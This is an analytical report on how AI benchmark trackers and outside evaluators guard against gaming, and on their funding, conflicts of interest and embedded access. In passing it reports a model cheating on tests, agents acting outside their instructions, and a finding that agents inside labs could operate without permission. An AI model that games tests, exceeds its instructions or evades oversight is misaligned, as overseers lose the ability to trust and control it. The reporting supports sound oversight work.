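Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* also requires companies that host models to accept written terms. The companies may not identify the tracker's traffic and give it faster hardware, a lighter load or a different version of the model. Artificial Analysis can remove a company that does so from its rankings and publicly explain why.

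The check compares results for identical requests from the two kinds of account. It should detect a company that gives special treatment to an account it recognises, but it could miss one that recognises the questions, because both accounts would then get the same treatment. Artificial Analysis draws the prompts for each run of its speed tests from a large pool, which makes them harder to recognise. The check also can't be run until the model is on sale, so a score published on launch day may rest on a private connection that nobody has yet compared with the public one.

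ARC Prize cannot test anonymously because it asks companies to promise not to keep its questions, and an anonymous customer can't negotiate that promise. Instead, it relies on contracts and personal relationships with the developers. It also tests a commercial provider's models for its main leaderboard only if the provider earns more than $10 million a month from its interface. The theory is that a company with so many paying customers would hurt its business by tuning a model only for the benchmark. Smaller developers can submit results to a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify them.

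### Questions that developers have not seen

Testing a commercial model on secret questions means sending them to its developer's servers, so ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which are used to test commercial models, and 120 fully private ones, which ARC Prize uses for the final scoring of its own competition. The best-known models are therefore tested on the less secure set.

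Besides the promises not to keep data, ARC Prize mainly protects its benchmark by releasing a new version about once a year. It also checks how much better models score on the public tasks, which they can train on, than on the semi-private ones. If that gap shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The comparison doesn't help once a model gets nearly everything right on both.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together, these made up 42% of the 350 problems. Mathematicians would probably have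 found many of these errors sooner in a public benchmark. OpenAI could have checked more of the problems than any other outsider, because Epoch AI had given it most of the solutions.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids the risk of leaked answers by using 68 conjectures that had no known proof as of August 2026. There was therefore no solution for a sponsor to see or a model to memorise. Software called Lean checks each proof line by line. The remaining danger is that a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean's language, so that a model proves something easier. A Google project supplied 50 of the translations, and Epoch had an AI model write the other 18. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist.

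Claude Opus 5 may have been tuned to the format of a secret test, ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and in July 2026 it roughly quadrupled the record on the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Witness result is weak evidence that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3, since the two sets of games may require different skills.

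Trackers also depend on developers' models to mark answers. Language models do at least part of the marking in tests that make up 45% or more of Artificial Analysis' current index. For some tests, an OpenAI model only checks whether a response matches the official answer, which leaves little room for favouritism. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, models also judge which of two submissions has the better analysis and presentation.

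Artificial Analysis draws its judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce favouritism. But if every judge slightly preferred its own company's style, those three companies would all gain an advantage over developers with no judge on the panel, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

### Open records and fixed rules

Trackers make mistakes too, and publishing records helps other people find those mistakes. Epoch releases its test code and, for most of the benchmarks it runs, a log of everything the model wrote and how the software marked it. For FrontierMath, it can release logs only for the public problems. ARC Prize publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 games, so anyone can watch how a model reached its score.

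Developers rarely give enough detail for trackers to resolve a disagreement. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch averaged 16 runs and got 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance variation in Epoch's runs can't explain a gap that large. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Epoch later found close agreement for eight leading models, but this case shows that such agreement isn't universal.

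The three trackers treat random error differently:

| Tracker | Repeated runs | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Usually 16 on GPQA Diamond, 8 on MATH Level 5 | One standard error either side of the average |
| Artificial Analysis | 1 to 5 for each test in the current index | Aims for about 1 index point either side, with 95% confidence |
| ARC Prize | 1 | No average across runs |

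Epoch's error bars are narrower than the 95% intervals that many readers expect. If two models' bars just fail to touch, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 16% of the time, assuming independent errors of equal size. ARC Prize's results are even harder to interpret because they come from single runs. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. Without repeat runs, readers can't tell whether low reasoning effort lowered the score or the gap arose by chance.

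Trackers use labels to separate scores they measured themselves from scores they took from other sources. Epoch lists its own runs apart from results it collected elsewhere and gives a source for each figure. ARC Prize names the harness and reserves its "Verified" badge for scores it has checked. These labels help only if people who copy the scores copy the labels too. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that his gallery of models takes each total from Artificial Analysis' page, even if Artificial Analysis has published only an estimate while its own test is pending.

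A tracker can also bias a comparison, even unintentionally, by changing the rules after it has seen the scores. ARC Prize limits its own discretion with a published policy that requires it to release results within 30 days of a new model's launch and to explain why it left out any level of reasoning. Sponsors can't delay the results. Three academics review the policy, though not each result.

Even so, ARC Prize adopted its second harness after OpenAI complained about the first. The change was reasonable, but the complaint came from a developer with a poor score. Artificial Analysis issued four versions of its index in September 2026 alone and a major revision in October. Frequent changes keep the index useful as models improve, but they give the tracker repeated chances to favour one model over another. Scoring every model under the new version makes the comparison consistent, but the tracker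 may already know which models the new tests will help.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no hand-set weights. It places 264 models on one scale even though few of them have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar ability, but only if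 their ability is close to its difficulty.

Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives the other models a 90% range. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

An invented example shows how the index compares two models that have no test in common. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 130.

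| Invented scores | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 50% | not tested |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Model B scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 130. Model A scored 73% on the same benchmark, which puts its ability 10 points higher, at 140. Since A scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be about 10 points above A's ability, at 150. Model C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 150. The formula predicts that C would score 88% on the easy benchmark, which it didn't take.

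Suppose A's developer had reported 78% on the easy benchmark, while a tracker measured the other scores. That figure would be 5 points too high, the average gap in Donahue's comparison of developers' and outsiders' scores. A's ability would rise to about 143. Because A still scored 27% on the hard benchmark, the index would rate that benchmark as harder, at about 153, and C, another developer's model, would rise 3 points to 153 as well. That is more than the 2 points by which Astra led Fable 5.1 on the real index.

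The effect of a single score is much smaller in practice, because many models connect the benchmarks. Exaggeration would also do little harm if every developer inflated its scores on a test to a similar degree, because the index would treat the test as slightly easier and leave the models in much the same order. Bias arises when inflated scores are mixed with accurate ones, or when developers exaggerate by different amounts.

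According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch runs 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which leading models now score too high for the results to separate them. Exaggerated scores on these tests are more likely to distort the ratings of early models, and so the apparent speed of progress, than the ranking of current models.

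Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only their best results. It argues that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because their scores are published whether good or bad. But Epoch relies on the leaderboards' owners to check what developers submit, and one of the outside benchmarks, GDPval, is OpenAI's.

Epoch also uses each model's highest score across reasoning levels and hosts, which favours models that have had more runs even if no developer took part in the testing.

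A single scale also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses separate skill axes, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models. Epoch partly addresses the limits of a single scale by publishing separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering.

### What outsiders can't afford or reach

When Artificial Analysis began, it spent perhaps a few hundred dollars on all its testing. Models then answered short questions, often without reasoning first. They now work through long tasks with tools, and the tracker needs many runs to get a reliable average. When its founders spoke to Latent Space, the published cost of running its index assumed a single run of each test, so the tracker actually spent more.

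ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of an evaluation at $10,000 per run. All twelve of its published runs of Astra cost more than that at list prices, from $17,332 to $49,791, and the policy lists no exceptions. Developers may donate computing credits, which ARC Prize says it discloses and doesn't allow to affect its tests.

Budgets can also lower scores. Epoch allows a model one million tokens for each FrontierMath problem and makes it submit an answer soon after it has used 660,000. For the unsolved conjectures, Epoch counts a proof only if it cost no more than $300. Even with that limit, testing one model on all 68 can cost up to $20,400. A developer willing to spend more could get a higher score without misreporting anything.

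Independent trackers can find access to models harder to get than money. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened prompts for dangerous subjects and either refused those it flagged or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused testers. Artificial Analysis found that Opus had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, and included those answers in Fable's score.

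Another tester, Vals AI, published two versions. On GPQA Diamond, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus's help, which ranked it second, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which ranked it 94th. The first score better reflects what a customer who accepts the substitute would get, but neither score measures what Fable could do by itself.

ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days. Willison noted at Astra's launch in September that Fable 5 still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's rule protecting its questions had left readers without a comparison between two leading models. In other cases, the developer allows too little time for testing. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning, which its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to a "short testing window".

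Scores also go out of date when a developer changes the model. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with a modest amount of computation, at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% with far more, at an estimated $20,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the medium setting of the version OpenAI later released scored 53%. ARC Prize could correct the impression left by the preview's scores only by testing again. A developer can also adjust a model's safety filters at any time, which may change its scores even if the model itself stays the same.

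Trackers can't test models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch has no results of its own for models used only internally. In June 2026, independent testers could measure Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's public safeguards.

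## Who pays the independent trackers, and does it compromise them?

Trackers and evaluators need access to models, and many also rely on AI companies or their investors for money, computing credits or staff. These ties are well documented, but it is much less clear whether they have changed any published result, partly because hardly anyone has tested it. The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create.

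### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

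OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch was still finalising this held-out set in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25%, so it couldn't yet use the set to check the score. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

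Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed shortly before presenting o3 on 20 December. Epoch then announced the partnership, but it did not explain until January that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this either. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, though apparently not which one, and it told only some of them. It had also instructed them to keep their problems off email and shared editing sites to prevent leaks.

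Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI could have kept to this and still tested many experimental models on the problems, keeping whichever methods raised the score. Anthropic and Google had no such opportunity, so their models could look slightly worse next to OpenAI's than they should, even if Epoch ran every test fairly.

The held-out problems could reveal a large advantage of this kind but not a small one. For a model that scores about 25%, the standard error is 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.7 points on the other 250. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap between the scores is significant only if it exceeds:

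1.96 × √(6.1² + 2.7²) ≈ 13 points

OpenAI also has the text of the held-out problems, so its staff could in principle work out some of the answers.

Epoch kept control of its own tests. In April 2025 it published a score for the released version of o3 that was much lower than the one its sponsor had announced for an earlier version. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly from the start.

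It has continued to work for OpenAI, which also commissioned harder problems. These probably became part of the benchmark's top tier. In OpenAI's results for that tier, Claude Fable 5.1 solved only about four fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra. A developer without OpenAI's access can therefore do very well, but that access could explain a gap this small.

### Credits, donors, investors and former colleagues

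Some evaluators charge the developers they assess. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks for payment at market rates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Apollo also removes staff from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but an evaluator that relies on contracts for income still has a reason to want more of them.

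METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat such credits as a weaker basis for independence than a grant, because the provider can withdraw them at will. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the necessary resources were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and continue the tests.

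An evaluator could instead use donations to buy its tokens, though this would be expensive for a small non-profit. The developer could still refuse to provide a model before release.

Philanthropic money can come from people with a stake in AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces one such connection. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of money for non-profit work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. METR's recent income also includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects everyone understood the money would reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

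METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction, but the rule on its website doesn't mention investors. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, a rule that doesn't cover its funders' investments.

Commercial trackers have investors. Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by the University of California's investment office and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Arena ranks both companies' models and sells evaluations to companies on its leaderboard. Its investors and customers want people to trust the ranking, so Arena has a strong reason not to favour anyone openly. But it has more to lose from annoying a large customer than from annoying a university laboratory.

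People also move between AI developers and the organisations that track them. Bak-Coleman points to Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight. Guidelight belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that sets standards for outside evaluations. METR credits Tom Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI, in a report that assessed the company. Such a move doesn't necessarily make someone lenient. Cunningham criticised OpenAI's economic research when he left, so his history could just as easily make him harder on the company.

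### When a government does the testing

Government institutes don't need developers' money, but their governments want domestic companies to succeed. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, belongs to an international network of similar bodies. NIST, which houses CAISI, says CAISI's work there is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI therefore has a reason to welcome evidence that Chinese models are weak. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance.

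Such an interest could have influenced CAISI's 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro through the choice of benchmarks. CAISI fixed its list in advance, but it could still have chosen tests on which it expected American models to do well. Anyone can download V4 Pro, so outsiders can look into this by running it on other public benchmarks.

An institute in a country without a leading AI company could be a more neutral judge, if it had the means. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published records don't show it running any model. This doesn't prove that Kenya couldn't have repeated the tests, but the countries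 that stand to gain least from a ranking may also be the ones least able to check it.

Public money can also reduce evaluators' dependence on industry. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and METR earns a small part of its income from technical assistance to the European AI Office.

### The critics' case

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access their own employees have. He compared this with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges argues that METR could not do that job.

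The first objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would generally have a conflict of interest. The ties also extend to METR's early supporters. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

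Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR has no legal power either. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants.

That last objection would hold even if everyone at METR were scrupulous and had no friends at Anthropic. An evaluator that could lose its access may soften a finding without being asked. Developers can also keep working with the evaluators they find easiest to deal with, much as drug companies funded scientists whose methods already suited them. After several years, the most experienced evaluators would be those that developers had been willing to work with.

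Gyges overstates some of the other points. METR's staff may draw "non-profit salaries", but METR advertises base pay competitive with top AI labs. Its website lists 25 technical staff, which is few for the task but more than the handful of relevant people Gyges suggests. Gyges also accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage real oversight, but gives no direct evidence that this was his purpose.

METR once described its role much more modestly than Amodei did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* excerpts an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR has since taken on more formal work, but the statement supports Gyges's view that testing a company's models is a different job from supervising the company.

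Bak-Coleman maps the connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether the public would trust an environmental inspector with similar connections to BP and Shell.

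Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about public trust, so he doesn't need to show that any particular evaluation was wrong. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would then have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks the whole arrangement may fail that test.

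He expects defenders to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. Those facts would help in estimating how biased a particular report is, but they matter less to his argument, because a reader who sees the same few charities and companies behind most evaluators may distrust all the evaluators.

### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's main answer to such concerns is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce is a non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard on 4 December 2025. A citation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors. They work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively,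 so evaluators helped to write the rules for judging their own independence. This is common in young professions, but it makes outside criticism more useful.

In Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the findings.

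AEF-1's two main requirements on conflicts of interest are that the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the work. The checklist includes questions about particular conflicts, such as shareholdings and jobs.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies five gaps in these rules. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation. His father, who was asked to invest in the company, funds the organisation through a charity. While evaluating the company, the man receives a lucrative job offer from it. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

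The table compares his description of the standard with rules from science and medicine. PNAS is a general scientific journal, and the ICMJE is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose disclosure form many medical journals use.

| Alleged gap | AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman describes it | Rules in science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs, past consulting, job offers | The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | PNAS covers the previous 48 months and the ICMJE form 36 months; the form has no separate question about job offers |
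| Control by a competitor | Bars control by the developer under evaluation; a competitor's shareholding needs only disclosure | Two US heart associations let panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote |
| Family, friends and colleagues | Covers shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant | The ICMJE recognises personal relationships as a possible conflict |
| Hope of future access | No specific safeguard | The ICMJE form mainly covers past and present ties |
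| Donors' investments | No specific disclosure | Authors must name their funders, but the ICMJE form does not cover what the funders own |

The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover everything in the table, but it leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. Specific questions help because people often fail to recognise their own conflicts.

The first gap is real and would be easy to close. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the work for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which didn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report as evidence, so METR apparently revealed the talks even though the question didn't require it. Readers could therefore take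 the talks into account, but taking the evaluator off the assessment would have protected it better.

Bak-Coleman's example for the second gap is weaker. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still owns those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. But the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The obvious risk is that Goodfire would be too hard on OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to the arrangement.

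AEF-1's specific questions about personal relationships seem narrower than the medical rules. The last two gaps are weaker criticisms of AEF-1, because the ICMJE form doesn't close them either. The form does cover free equipment and materials, so an author who received large amounts of free computing should report it, as METR does. But even good disclosure only alerts readers to possible bias. In the drug trials that Oostrom compared, the sponsor's advantage was smaller among registered trials, which suggests that evaluators should also commit, before they know their results, to publishing them.

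AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further on some of these points. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, or do other significant business with it. This would rule out control by a competitor, though perhaps not a small investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies have no legal duty to follow it.

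### The case for the evaluators

METR's best defence is that it has published findings that developers would rather not have seen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this on 5 November, less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares for public sale, when bad news could have been especially costly. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would probably have left out the warning or waited to publish it.

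METR also publicised GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Epoch AI published a low score for o3 and reported that many FrontierMath problems were faulty. The second disclosure damaged its own reputation and a product it had sold to OpenAI.

These examples are good evidence that neither funding nor access stops evaluators from criticising developers. They don't show whether an evaluator with no ties to developers would have been harsher. In the November review, METR still endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion, and nobody without similar access could check whether the endorsement was justified.

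Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but it doesn't give an evaluator control over its evidence or its report. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had 10 working days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR explained the agreement and the editing in a note at the top, so readers could judge how much weight to give it.

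METR has many funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. Its website names them but doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if one withdrew. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the group's confidentiality rules cover information about funding and relationships with AI companies. METR may have good reasons to keep some of this private, but critics then have to rely on its judgement about which conflicts to disclose.

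Evaluators also have trouble finding qualified people who have no ties to industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators who understand frontier models and how tests of them can go wrong, but who own no Anthropic shares. Many people learn these skills by working for a developer or alongside one. If evaluators hired only people who had been away from the industry for at least 48 months, then at the end of 2026 even their most recently departed recruits would have left around the time ChatGPT was released. This is a strong argument for hiring people with recent ties, but it doesn't justify leaving those ties off a checklist, because disclosing a tie doesn't have to disqualify anyone. Journals such as PNAS, for example, require authors to disclose past jobs without banning them from publishing.

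Finally, evaluators have few other sources of money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* says philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. No company could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing payment, though the companies could still influence the whole field if they controlled who received the money. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators.

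Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either plan could make them less dependent on individual companies, but neither would give them a legal right to see a model. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

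### Has anyone tested whether funding changes the results?

The most convincing test would resemble Oostrom's study of drug trials. Evaluators with different funding would assess the same models, with the same access and without seeing each other's conclusions. If those with closer ties to a developer consistently judged its models safer or more capable, funding or selection would be a likely explanation. Researchers could also follow evaluators over time to see whether their judgements change when they gain or lose a developer's support.

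No published study appears to have compared the findings of AI evaluators with different funding. Bak-Coleman maps connections, and Adan and colleagues examine who controls the resources, but neither makes this comparison. The earlier research on academics' industry ties doesn't compare findings by funding either.

Epoch's reruns of GPQA Diamond allow a rough check of whether it favours its sponsor, OpenAI. Epoch's score for GPT-5 was 1.2 points lower than OpenAI's own figure. For the other six developers that had published their own scores, Epoch's were 1.1 points lower on average, so it treated OpenAI's model about the same as the others. But the margin of error is too wide to rule out a bias of almost 5 points, and a multiple-choice test gives a tracker little room for favouritism.

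Bias is more likely in judgements about danger, where evaluators have to interpret incomplete evidence, but researchers have far fewer of these to compare. Suppose ties to a developer raised the share of favourable conclusions from 50% to 64%, as large an effect as company sponsorship had on results in Cochrane's medical review. Researchers would need about 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if two evaluators assessed each model, since differences between the models would then matter less.

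The Forum's letter would help produce such pairs, because it asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But SecureBio specialises in biological risks, so its conclusions can't be compared directly with METR's findings about automated research. To get comparable results, Anthropic would have to give at least two of the three the same question.

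## Does working inside a company give evaluators better evidence or less independence?

Working inside a company can give evaluators both better evidence and less independence. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The data included test scores for unreleased models, which outsiders could not have measured. But Anthropic had a contractual right to remove information from METR's public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's judgement was better informed than outside testing would have allowed, but readers had to take much of it on trust.

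### How evaluators got inside

In its earlier work for Anthropic, METR mostly reviewed the company's own arguments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR could see what Anthropic was leaving out, but Anthropic had chosen the question and written the argument.

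METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

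The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked the results and left. Nothing suggests this happened, but the rule could leave a gap in the evidence like the one unpublished drug trials leave in medical journals.

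Developers promised evaluators more independence in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

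On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who work for outside organisations but get employee-like access inside a developer. More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which would benefit if developers accepted the letter's conditions.

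Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

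The table compares the letter's five conditions with Anthropic's arrangements at that point.

| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangements by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings | No veto over METR's reports; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Several organisations take part and can report where they disagree | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with other organisations in early talks |
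| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and evidence, with limited and temporary redactions, and can speak directly to the board | Redactions in preset categories, on which METR can comment; no time limit reported |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | No specific protection reported |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | For METR, roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have |

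Accenture fits the first condition less well than METR does. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, while METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

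OpenAI's promise of editorial independence doesn't guarantee that Goodfire and its other embedded assessors will be able to publish all their evidence. Anthropic had made a similar promise before its redactions in November, which showed how much a developer can remove while still letting an evaluator state its conclusions.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

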